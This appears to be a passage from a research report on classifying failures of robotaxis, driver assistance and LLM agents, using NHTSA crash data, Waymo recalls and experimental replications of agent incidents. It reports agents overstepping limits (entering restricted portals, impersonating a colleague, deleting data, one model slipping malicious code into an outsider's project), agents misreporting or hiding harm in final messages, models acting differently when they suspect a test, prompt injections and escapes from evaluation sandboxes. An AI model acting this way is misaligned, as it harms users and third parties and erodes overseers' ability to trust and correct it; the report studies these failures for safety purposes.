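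Even a public answer would not show whether the incident involved a precondition failure. Because the question concerns the moment of the incident, "no" could describe a car that set off in a snowstorm it was not built for, which is a precondition failure, or one that encountered the snowstorm partway through its trip, which is a lapsed condition. "Yes" doesn't rule out a precondition failure either, because the question leaves out permissions and most facts, such as whether a lane was open.

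The reports on driver assistance are much less complete, because most of these cars belong to private owners and a manufacturer may not find out about a crash unless somebody tells it. Consumer Reports cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when federal investigators called. The counts below therefore cover only automated driving systems.

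### Who hit whom

NHTSA analysts read reports of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 and assigned each crash a type. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents the results, mostly for the 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles.

| Crash type | Crashes | Another vehicle hit the automated one | The automated vehicle hit another | Neither, or not stated |
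|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 446 | 434 | 12 | 0 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 303 | 285 | 18 | 0 |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 287 | 191 | 10 | 86 |
| Single-vehicle forward impact | 144 | 0 | 0 | 144 |
| All other types | 257 | Not given | Not given | 257 |

(Wiacek's rear-end figures add up to 447, one more than his total, so the table takes one off the larger group.)

The automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in only 3% of the rear-end crashes and 6% of the sideswipes. In about 60% of all crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was stationary. A car waiting at a red light has usually had neither a precondition failure nor an execution failure, so most of these reports seem to describe an external cause.

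The recoding rule is that a crash has an external cause if another vehicle ran into the automated one from behind, from the side while travelling the same way, or while reversing. The upper figure adds every crash whose type doesn't show who hit whom:

```
another vehicle hit it: 434 + 285 + 191      =   910 of 1,437 = 63%
+ miscellaneous and other types (86 + 257)   = 1,253 of 1,437 = 87%
```

Among the 1,033 crashes with no safety driver on board, the cautious figure is also 63% (653 crashes), so safety drivers don't explain the result.

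The rule favors automated cars, because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag can cause another vehicle to hit it. Among rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit a car with its automated system engaged, the automated car was slowing down in 9% of those without a safety driver and 17% of those with one, or about 50 crashes in total.

It is doubtful for a different reason whether some sideswipes had an external cause. About a quarter of those involving cars without a safety driver happened while picking up passengers. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) quotes reports on the same set of crashes, including one in which a rider opened a rear door as a passenger car passed. The rider's action did the harm, so the cause is external, but the robotaxi's software had chosen where to stop. If all of these pick-up crashes and all 50 braking crashes belonged in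 other categories, the share with an external cause would fall from 63% to about 56%. The crash types also don't show how often a car stopped where no car should.

None of this measures how safe the vehicles are. NHTSA doesn't adjust the counts for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive, and it warns against using the counts to compare companies.

### Why crash types cannot split the rest

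That leaves 40 crashes in which the automated vehicle drove or reversed into another vehicle and 144 in which it ran into something else by itself. Together they make up 13% of the total.

The system was engaged at impact in only 21 of the 40 crashes. In 16 others a safety driver had deliberately switched it off, and in three it was not engaged for some other reason. The table does not distinguish crashes probably caused by the software's mistake, such as when a driver takes over half a second before a collision, from those caused by a new mistake the driver makes after taking over, such as clipping a parked van.

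The 144 forward impacts include 111 with stationary or other objects, 21 with pedestrians or animals, and 12 with parked vehicles. Espeland reports that debris on the road accounts for 17% of the 106 crashes without a safety driver, speed bumps and other contact under the car for 13%, chains, cables and ropes for 12%, and automatic gate arms for 10%.

NHTSA's analysts could have given the same code to four different kinds of crash involving a gate arm. If the car failed to detect a lowered arm and drove into it, that is an execution failure. If it stopped at the arm and then set off before the arm had risen, that is a precondition failure. If the arm was up when the car started through and then came down on the car's roof, a condition that held at the start lapsed. If another driver knocked the arm into the path of a waiting car, the cause was external.

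To separate precondition failures from execution failures, a coder has to decide what counts as a step in driving. Most of a journey is continuous steering and speed control, with no separate steps that the car could refuse to start. Manoeuvres such as setting off from a stop, changing lanes, turning onto a ramp, reversing and pulling over are separate steps. Starting one of these when a condition for it is not met is a precondition failure. If a car fails to brake for an obstacle while following its lane, that is an execution failure, because reacting to obstacles is part of driving.

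If a coder treated "the road ahead is clear" as a precondition for driving each metre, every collision would count as a precondition failure. The same problem arises when a coder divides the robot's grip into steps that are too small.

Some incidents are hard to classify even when the facts are public. On 23 January 2026, a car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA's *Investigation* PE26001, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off hours, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. The cause was external if no driver could have stopped in time, but it was an execution failure if a careful driver would have slowed to a crawl on that street at that hour. The investigation's opening summary doesn't give enough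 information to tell which, so the incident stays unclassified.

Precondition failures, execution failures and lapsed conditions together account for roughly 13% to 37% of all the crash reports, and the data don't show how much each contributes. The true share could be below 13%, because some forward impacts have other causes, such as a deer leaping in front of the car.

### Tempe, San Francisco and Autopilot

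Full investigations provide information that crash types do not. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and makes recommendations, while NHTSA can open defect investigations and enforce recalls.

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. It was also designed to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause.

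At the step level this is an execution failure, since the car was following its lane and failed to brake. The task level is less clear. The NTSB also found that Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. People do that on city roads, so the car was arguably unfit for its setting from the start of the test, which would make the whole drive a precondition failure. By contrast, most of the LLM agent cases were precondition failures at the step level and execution failures at the task level.

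The Cruise accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved two separate events, a collision and then the dragging of a pedestrian. A human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her too. That collision had an external cause. After the car stopped, its software, which had wrongly registered a side impact, began to pull the car over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman, who was underneath it, about 20 feet.

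Pulling over was a separate step, and the car could have stayed where it was. The step's precondition, that nobody was beneath or in front of the car, was false. The dragging is therefore a precondition failure at the step level, even though the car may have pulled over smoothly. At the task level it is an execution failure, because nothing was wrong with starting the drive. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles so that the software would keep a car stationary after this kind of crash. A database that gives each crash one type would probably record only a collision with a pedestrian and omit the decision to pull over, which the car could have refused.

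Unlike a driverless system, Tesla's Autopilot requires a human to supervise it. Teslas running on Autopilot drove into the sides of trucks crossing the highway in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's instructions said the steering feature was for limited-access highways, which have no cross traffic. Neither road was a limited-access highway, but the software let the drivers switch Autopilot on.

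Switching the system on is a step that the car could have refused, and the setting was unsuitable in a way relevant to the crashes, so both are precondition failures at the step level. They are also precondition failures at the task level, because the driver gave the system the job of driving on that road. This coding is open to dispute, because the NTSB placed part of the blame on truck drivers who failed to yield, and Tesla told the NTSB that operational design domain limits don't apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them. If Tesla is right, no precondition was missing, and the crashes were mainly failures of human supervision. The coding here follows Tesla's own instructions, because a manufacturer's written limit is better evidence of what a system is fit for than the manufacturer's later view of who should enforce that limit.

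| Incident | Step level | Task level |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Execution failure | Precondition failure if the software was unfit for the road, otherwise execution failure |
| Cruise, first impact | External cause | External cause |
| Cruise, dragging | Precondition failure (fact) | Execution failure |
| Tesla, Williston and Delray Beach | Precondition failure (setting) | Precondition failure (setting) |
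| Waymo, Santa Monica | Unclassified | Unclassified |

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and remain stopped until the signals end. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped and then moved too soon.

NHTSA's *Investigation* PE25013 describes a car that stopped for a school bus, then turned right to avoid the bus's front corner, turned left to pass in front of it, and drove down the road along its whole left side. The car passed the extended crossing arm, with students getting off nearby, and then the stop arm. The steering was rather skilful, but the car should not have set off at all. The incident is therefore a precondition failure at the step level, but an execution failure at the task level because the trip itself was ordinary.

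The cause was a conflict between two rules in the software. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how the system predicted other road users' actions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road. Waymo traced 12 traffic citations but no collisions to the fault, and updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November 2025.

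The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was loading students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

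A coder should record this incident as a precondition failure that a start check missed, separately from failures in which nobody checked. The software identified the right condition, held the car still and sent the question to a person, who answered it incorrectly. The account is preliminary and doesn't explain the mistake.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished its update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

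### Waymo's recalls, coded in full

A recall describes a defect rather than a single accident and usually explains what the car did wrong. Waymo has filed few enough recalls to classify them all. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports six up to June 2026, and the company filed two more that November.

| Filed | What the cars did | Step level |
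|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Hit a pickup truck on tow after misjudging its path | Execution failure |
| June 2024 | Hit a telephone pole while pulling over | Unclear |
| May 2025 | Hit chains and gates at low speed | Unclear |
| December 2025 | Set off again while a school bus still had its signals on | Precondition failure (permission) |
| May 2026 | Slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | Unclear |
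| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Precondition failure (permission) |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Precondition failure (permission) |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Precondition failure (permission) |

The rule for manoeuvres applies here, but three recalls are hard to classify under it. The car that hit the pole had begun to pull over, which is a separate step, but the fault could lie in either starting the manoeuvre or steering it. A closed gate means drivers must keep out, so driving into one might count as either entering without permission or failing to see the gate.

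The flood incident is the hardest to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit that detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. This was a precondition failure if entering the water counts as a separate step, since that step's precondition was false, but an execution failure if the car was only following its lane and failed to stop.

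```
clear precondition failures   = 4 of 8 = 50%
+ the three unclear recalls   = 7 of 8 = 88%
```

In all four clear cases, the vehicle lacked permission to proceed because a sign, a signal or an official required traffic to stop or keep out. The freeway recalls include several incidents of this type. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven that drove between the cones of a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. In some cases the software had not recognised the construction zone, and in others it had given too much weight to avoiding different freeway hazards. These faults need different repairs, although both led cars to enter closed sections of road.

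The result reverses again at the task level, where the action is the whole trip. All eight recalls are then execution failures, because a passenger was entitled to order the trip and the car was in service, unless the cars were unfit for the setting. As interim measures, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may operate in response to the flood, and took them off freeways entirely in response to the closed lanes. If those decisions show that the earlier limits were too wide, the flood and both freeway recalls are also precondition failures at the task level, which gives three of eight, or 38%. But this judges the earlier trips by a later decision, so 38% is safer as the top of a range that starts at zero.

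Waymo had first tried a software fix for construction zones. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June 2026 and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

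This count excludes other companies' recalls. In July 2026, Amazon-owned Zoox recalled all of its robotaxis after one drove into a fire scene apparently obscured by smoke (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*). The incident could be a precondition failure, like the closed lanes, or an execution failure, like a missed obstacle, depending on whether anything marked the scene as closed.

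Eight recalls are too few for a reliable percentage, and they probably overrepresent precondition failures, which are easier to notice. School bus cameras record passing cars, and police officers notice when a robotaxi ignores them, but a car that brakes slightly late is less likely to be recorded. The recalls up to May 2025 all concern collisions with objects, while the five since then concern situations in which the cars should not have proceeded. The way the cars fail may have changed, or they may have encountered these situations more often. The May 2025 recall covered 1,212 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and the closed-lane recall covered 4,488.

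A precondition failure requires harm, and Waymo reported no collisions from either the school-bus fault or the closed lanes. Strictly, most of the incidents behind those two recalls are therefore unsafe starts that happened to cause no harm. For the same reason, they would not appear in NHTSA's crash reports, which typically involve another driver hitting a stationary robotaxi.

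## Controlled replications of agent incidents

The shares for LLM agents, robots and vehicles all depend on labels that people or models assigned after reading a record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such labels can't show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They looked at ActBench, a collection of 24,000 test runs in which agents encounter malicious text meant to mislead them. Responses from online services carried that text in 85% of the successful attacks, but also in 85% of the test cases. The figure for successful attacks therefore mostly reflects how the designers built the collection, rather than any unusual danger from services.

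Testing a supposed cause requires changing it and running the agent again. Wang and colleagues did this for 96 of the 199 incidents in their catalogue.

### Turning a report into an experiment

Wang and colleagues treat each report as a causal claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard, an action and a harm. The hazard is the feature of the environment to which the report attributes the harm. In the Replit case, the task is to fix a broken search in a demo application, and the environment is a code repository during a freeze. The hazard is that the application's tests use the same database as the live site. The action is running the tests, and the harm is the loss of 1,206 records.

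LLM agents then build two offline copies of the incident, one with the hazard and one without it. The copy without the hazard, called the matched control, keeps everything else, including whatever made the action attractive. In the Replit control, the agent still has a bug to fix and tests to run, but the tests create their tables in a temporary database. Several models attempt the task repeatedly in both copies.

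After each session, a program inspects the files, database rows, payments and sent mail to decide whether harm occurred. It does not use the agent's own account, which can be unreliable. In 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136 harmful sessions, the model's final message omitted or denied the harm.

The effect of the hazard on a model is the difference between two harm rates:

```
effect = harm rate with the hazard - harm rate without the hazard
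```

One replication concerns an incident in Australia, where the government opened an investigation in September 2026 after an OpenAI agent accessed health portals, including Medicare statistics. In the rebuilt version, harm means that the agent enters the restricted area of a statistics portal with the browser's saved sign-in. Five models together did so in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 30 control sessions. Wang and colleagues later repeated the replication with one of the five, GPT-5.6-luna:

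```
five models together:     14/15 - 0/30 = 93% - 0% = 93 percentage points
GPT-5.6-luna, repeated:   21/30 - 0/60 = 70% - 0% = 70 percentage points
```

By Fisher's exact test, the probability of a result as lopsided as the first is about 1 in 11 billion if the hazard made no difference. The saved sign-in made entry possible, but the task did not include permission to enter, so this is a precondition failure at the step level.

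Each build must pass several checks. A scripted reckless program must cause harm in the incident copy but not in any control. Another program compares the two copies to confirm that they differ only in the hazard, and a model from a different company judges whether ordinary work on the task would lead to the hazard. Builders may fill gaps in a report with neutral defaults, but they may not add a rule, deadline or hint that is not in the report.

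### How often the harm came back

The researchers built 108 replications of the 96 incidents and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions without it. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 549 control sessions.

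| Outcome for the five models | Replications |
|---|---|
| Supported: significantly more harm with the hazard than without | 32 |
| Suggestive: some harm with the hazard, but not a significant difference | 23 |
| Not reproduced: no harm in any session with the hazard | 51 |
| Harm, but no finished control | 2 |

Wang and colleagues then investigated the 51 failures. With older or weaker models, 23 of them reproduced without any change to the build. Another 16 reproduced after a change, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product that the report had left out. In some attacks, for instance, the product's interface automatically loads an image in the agent's reply, and loading the image sends data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. The remaining 12 never reproduced.

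That gives the study's headline figure of 96 out of 108, or 89%. This count is generous because one harmful session by any model is enough to count. For example, only the small model Llama-3.1-8B repeated the $441,000 wallet transfer, so that replication shows that an agent can make the mistake, but not that current agents do. Requiring statistical support lowers the figure to 32 out of 108, or 30%. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

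Differences between replications explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explain 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39. This suggests that harm depends more on an agent's surroundings and task than on which of these models runs it, which is a reason to look for causes in the conditions that exist before an action.

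However, the 2% applies only to these five models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found much larger differences between models after an incident of its own. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into the project of a real software maintainer unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of this kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Some of the gap may come from newer Anthropic models recognising the scenarios as tests of their behaviour, but that would not explain the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5.

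### Why the agents took the harmful step

To explain individual failures, Wang and colleagues cut off 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step in each. They had the same model choose that step again five times with the context unchanged, and again after each of several edits. For example, one edit removed the task's request for the step, and others added a warning to the first or last tool output. An edit counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm by a clear statistical margin and a neutral note of equal length did not.

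| Finding at the harmful step | Sessions (of 208) |
|---|---|
| The task asked for the step: removing the request or its pressure halves the harm | 63 |
| The agent never saw the hazard: an early or a late warning each halves the harm | 53 |
| The agent needed the rule repeated in the user's message | 32 |
| The agent followed a third party's text, with no attacker | 21 |
| Only an early warning halves the harm | 19 |
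| The agent followed an attacker's text | 13 |
| Only a late warning halves the harm | 6 |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway: no edit halves the harm | 42 |
| Rare slip: the model seldom repeats the harmful choice | 14 |

The first seven rows add up to 207 but cover only 118 sessions, because 62 of those sessions had more than one cause. The task's request, an unseen hazard or both were causes in 94 sessions, so 63 + 53 − 94 = 22 sessions had both. The last two rows don't overlap with any others, which leaves 208 − 118 − 42 − 14 = 34 sessions without an explanation.

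These rows cover only why a model chose a step, so none of them measures execution failures. If running the tests would erase the live database, running them is a precondition failure whether the agent did not know this, was following instructions or was careless.

Some of the 63 sessions may also be precondition failures at the task level, because someone could have refused the task if it asked for the harmful step. The row doesn't show how many, since it also includes sessions in which only pressure mattered. A start check that supplies a missing fact would be most likely to help in the 53 sessions with an unseen hazard. In the 42 sessions where the agent acted anyway, information was apparently not enough, and a check would have needed to be able to block the step.

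The figure of 42 is probably too high, though, because the statistical test is very strict. With five repeats on each side, a drop in harm passes the test only if it is from five out of five to zero. A session with harm in four of its five unchanged repeats would therefore count as "acted anyway" even if a warning removed the harm completely. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash account for 37 of the 42, so the row also provides little information about the other three models.

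The 14 sessions with rare slips are also precondition failures at the step level, because the model's mistake was deciding to start a harmful step, not carrying out a proper one badly. These slips look most like execution failures because the same model usually chose better.

### A warning that names the hazard

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues changed one element of the environment or task and reran whole sessions. For each model, they chose the 7 to 11 replications it failed most often, so harm was already very common before the change.

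| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note stating the fact only | 58% to 82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67% to 100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

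In the Replit replication, the effective note stated that the tests drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions with notes of this kind. The neutral notes were the same length and appeared in the same places, so an interruption alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed a similar pattern when a model judged them. The agent's text did not name the hazard before the harmful step in any of 164 harmful sessions. A tool output had shown the hazard in 64 of them, and in 15 the agent quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk.

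Simple ignorance is unlikely to explain this. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that agents scored almost perfectly when asked about risks in general, did worse at identifying them in a concrete case, and did worse still at avoiding them. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,249 decisions and found that the most common way models acted unsafely was to miss the risk and then do as asked. But even when Llama-3.1-8B described the consequences, about half of its actions were still unsafe.

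General advice to be careful also helps. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, told agents that operate computers to pause and reflect on the context before each step. Claude Opus 4's rate of blindly pursuing its goal fell from 63% to 21%, which is still substantial. The effect can't be compared directly with that of the specific warnings, because the tasks were different.

The warning result is limited because the researchers already knew what would go wrong. A company can warn its agent that a test suite erases live data only after discovering this itself. The experiment shows that missing information caused much of the harm, but it doesn't show that anyone could have supplied the information in time.

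Järviniemi and colleagues found an exception when they replayed the July incident by editing Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work and letting it continue with simulated tools. Even with 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet connection was real, the model continued its attack in every run. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. When asked directly, the model usually said that the attack would harm a real person. Facts about the harm made no difference and the prohibition mostly worked, which is roughly the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found.

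Part of the contrast comes from the choice of cases. Wang and colleagues repeated rules only in replications that already had a rule and that the model had already failed, so the rules had little chance to look effective. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorised. Claude Code exceeded its authority in 17.1% of runs without the statement and 0% with it, although the agent's permissions were the same in both versions. Writing a permission down can therefore prevent a precondition failure, at least in ordinary tasks.

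### Why the design favours precondition failures

The method varies something that is present before the action, such as an unmet precondition, so it finds precondition failures far more easily than execution failures. Counting the supported replications as confirmed precondition failures and everything else as possible execution failures would therefore be misleading.

The checks on each build strengthen this bias, because a control fails if a reckless run can cause the harm in it. Suppose an agent has permission to move the right files to the right folder but scrambles them on the way. This might happen with or without any particular hazard, so no control would be free of the harm, and the incident would be hard to replicate. The near-zero harm in controls is therefore partly a result of the design. It shows that the hazard matters, but not that agents rarely make mistakes when carrying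 out a legitimate action.

The selection of incidents supports the same conclusion. At most six of the 108 replications concern fabrication or failure escalation, the two root causes that most clearly describe poor execution. Three of the five models caused no harm in the four fabrication replications, and four of the five caused none in the two failure escalation replications.

Even a supported result doesn't settle the category, because a hazard isn't always an unmet precondition. Wang and colleagues list a long inbox as the hazard in the OpenClaw email deletions. A long inbox is no reason to refuse a deletion. It is a difficulty that can make an agent lose an instruction, and the unmet precondition is the missing permission to delete. A coder still has to apply the six questions after the experiment. (GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 33 attempts at this replication, so the mechanism remains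 unconfirmed for that model.)

An experiment that can confirm execution failures has to keep the environment fixed and change the action instead. Canale and Soulis (2026) do this in *ReplayRCA*, a test set in a simulated retailer's back office. They restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, substitute one action that another model proposes, and let the original agent continue five times. They also replay the agent's original action five times as a placebo, and subtract its success rate:

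```
repair effect = success rate after the new action - success rate after the original action
```

In one run, an agent worked out a customer's compensation for late deliveries but left something required out of the email it sent. With a corrected email, all five continuations of the run succeeded, compared with one of five with the original. The agent was allowed to email the customer, so this is probably an execution failure, although someone classifying the incident could argue that a complete message is a precondition for sending it.

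Thirteen models diagnosed 62 agent failures. Their proposed repairs included 419 that made the agent read something it had skipped, which raised the success rate by 41 points, and 373 that redid the faulty operation directly, which raised it by 47 points. The first kind of repair resembles adding a missing check before the start, and the second resembles correcting poor execution, so neither kind of mistake seems rare when the experiment allows both. The repair counts can't be converted into shares of precondition and execution failures, because several models proposed repairs for the same failure, and an operation such as a refund may need redoing if its amount was wrong before it started. The failures also come from small models on artificial tasks.

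In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) proposes a related method that has the same model choose one step again and measures how the outcomes change. All such methods depend on restoring the earlier state accurately. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored apparently identical snapshots of a test environment, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at one setting and 20 of 24 at another, because the snapshots omitted the position of a random-number generator. Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by using an environment without randomness, and they verify every restored observation.

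### Simulated worlds and a single agent loop

The replications run on synthetic data in closed containers or simulated services, and a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected an evaluation and in 39% of the others. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that handcrafted evaluations make models suspect a test much more often than real use does. Harm rates in simulations may therefore be too low. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that they could also be too high if a model takes risks because it believes nothing is real.

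Simulations that pause while the model thinks also miss cases where a condition stops holding before the model acts. *RT-Safe* (2026) compared a simulated world that paused in this way with one that kept moving. Models completed over 90% of tasks in both, but the share completed safely fell from 19.8% in the paused world to 0.7% in the moving one. Wang and colleagues' agents mostly take turns with their environment, so conditions have little chance to change while an agent is deciding.

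Some incidents are also too large to rebuild. To replicate part of the Hugging Face break-in, Wang and colleagues ran 70 agents at once and gave half of them tasks they couldn't finish. Eleven of those 35 asked for help on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. When the configuration listed a read-only site instead of the board, none of 70 agents posted. The experiment reproduces how the agents began to coordinate, but not the break-in itself, which relied on weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems.

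All the main results come from one agent loop, the program that passes instructions to a model and runs the actions the model chooses. Wang and colleagues therefore reran ten replications of destructive actions in two commercial products, with approval prompts switched off. GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions in both Codex CLI and the researchers' loop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions in Claude Code, compared with 4 of 30 in the loop.

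That agreement is weaker than it looks because all the harm the products caused came from one replication, in which the agent copies files whose contents are stored in iCloud. The copies are empty placeholders, but they pass the user's own check, and the agent then deletes the originals. Neither product caused any harm in the other nine replications, but three sessions each are too few to detect an occasional failure.

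Qu and colleagues give a stronger reason not to rely on results from a single agent loop. In about 7,500 runs on harmless requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which agent product it was in. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates. An estimate that models explain only 2% of the variance does not account for this variation between products.

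### Rebuilds that disagreed and reports that never reproduced

Two builders using the same loop can turn one report into different tests. GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without access to the existing versions. The overall harm rates were close, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new builds and 11 of 33 for the old ones, but the two sets agreed on whether an incident reproduced in only 6 of the 11 cases. The overall rates are therefore more reliable than the verdict on any one report. Another seven of the replications that had reproduced, including five of the 32 supported ones, had no control that differed from the incident copy only in the hazard, so part of their measured effect may come from something else.

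Of the 12 replications that never reproduced the reported incident, five failed because no model took the reported step. Three of these were escapes from evaluation environments, where nothing in the rebuilt task gave the agent a reason to leave. The other two were prompt injections that Claude Haiku 4.5 identified as attacks and refused to follow.

The other seven were deletions and cloud operations, including versions of the Kiro and Terraform incidents. The incident reports describe the harmful command but very little of the conversation and tool outputs that preceded it, so the builders had to guess at the rest. Failing to replicate one of these incidents therefore doesn't show that its report is false.

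## Logged agent runs: failures that never become news

Researchers who study logged runs can read every message and tool output and count failures that no victim would bother to report. They can therefore test whether precondition failures still look common in a record that includes every failure.

### Failing at a task and causing harm

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

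The task failed because the agent messaged the wrong person and never checked. The agent also caused slight harm by renaming an account without permission. Someone coding the harm would call this a precondition failure, but someone coding the failed task would call it an execution failure, because the agent did a legitimate job badly.

Task failure and harm also occur separately. A wrong answer to a test question harms nobody, while an agent may do serious damage by deleting exactly the files it was told to delete. Most failures in the logs are harmless. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task, and found that none affected outside systems. Precondition and execution failures involve harm by definition, so the recodings of failed runs below use the two terms by analogy.

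### Where failed runs first go wrong

Wang, Wen and colleagues had the model Claude read each run and identify the earliest fault that led to its failure. In 13 runs, the fault was already present when the team of agents received its task, usually because a managing agent had passed on a garbled version of the task or a different task. If those 13 count as precondition failures at the task level, the recoded share is 13 of 95, or 14%. Most of the rest are execution failures, and a few began with a fault in a tool or the surroundings.

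Models are unreliable at this kind of coding. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the best model working alone attributed only 18% of failures correctly. Claude did better at timing. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had human labels, it placed the first fault within one step of the mistake people had judged decisive. The 14% depends mainly on timing, so it is more trustworthy than a share based on the type of fault.

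Human annotators also find that failures usually start early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents and traced most failures to epistemic errors, which are errors in what the agent knows or believes. These errors typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. But an early error doesn't mean that the agent should never have started the job.

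Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) compiled the largest collection for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, with 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from discussions on GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. Each record describes a single fault, so one discussion can supply several records. The researchers also noted the stage of work at which each fault entered or, if that was unclear, first appeared.

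| Stage | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the model or its training | 120 | 72 |
| Planning | 99 | 70 |
| Carrying out steps and adjusting them | 122 | 925 |
| Interpreting the goal, or writing the final answer | 56 | 129 |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the other stages from the totals.)

It would be a mistake to read the 925 GitHub records (77%) as execution failures at the step level. An agent that runs a command on the wrong folder does so while carrying out the job, but the command itself still has an unmet precondition. The stages are more useful at the task level. An agent that misunderstands its goal starts without the right task, and a model with a serious weakness may be unfit for the job from the outset:

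```
goal interpretation, at most          129 of 1,196 = 11%
+ inherited from the model (72)     = 201 of 1,196 = 17%
```

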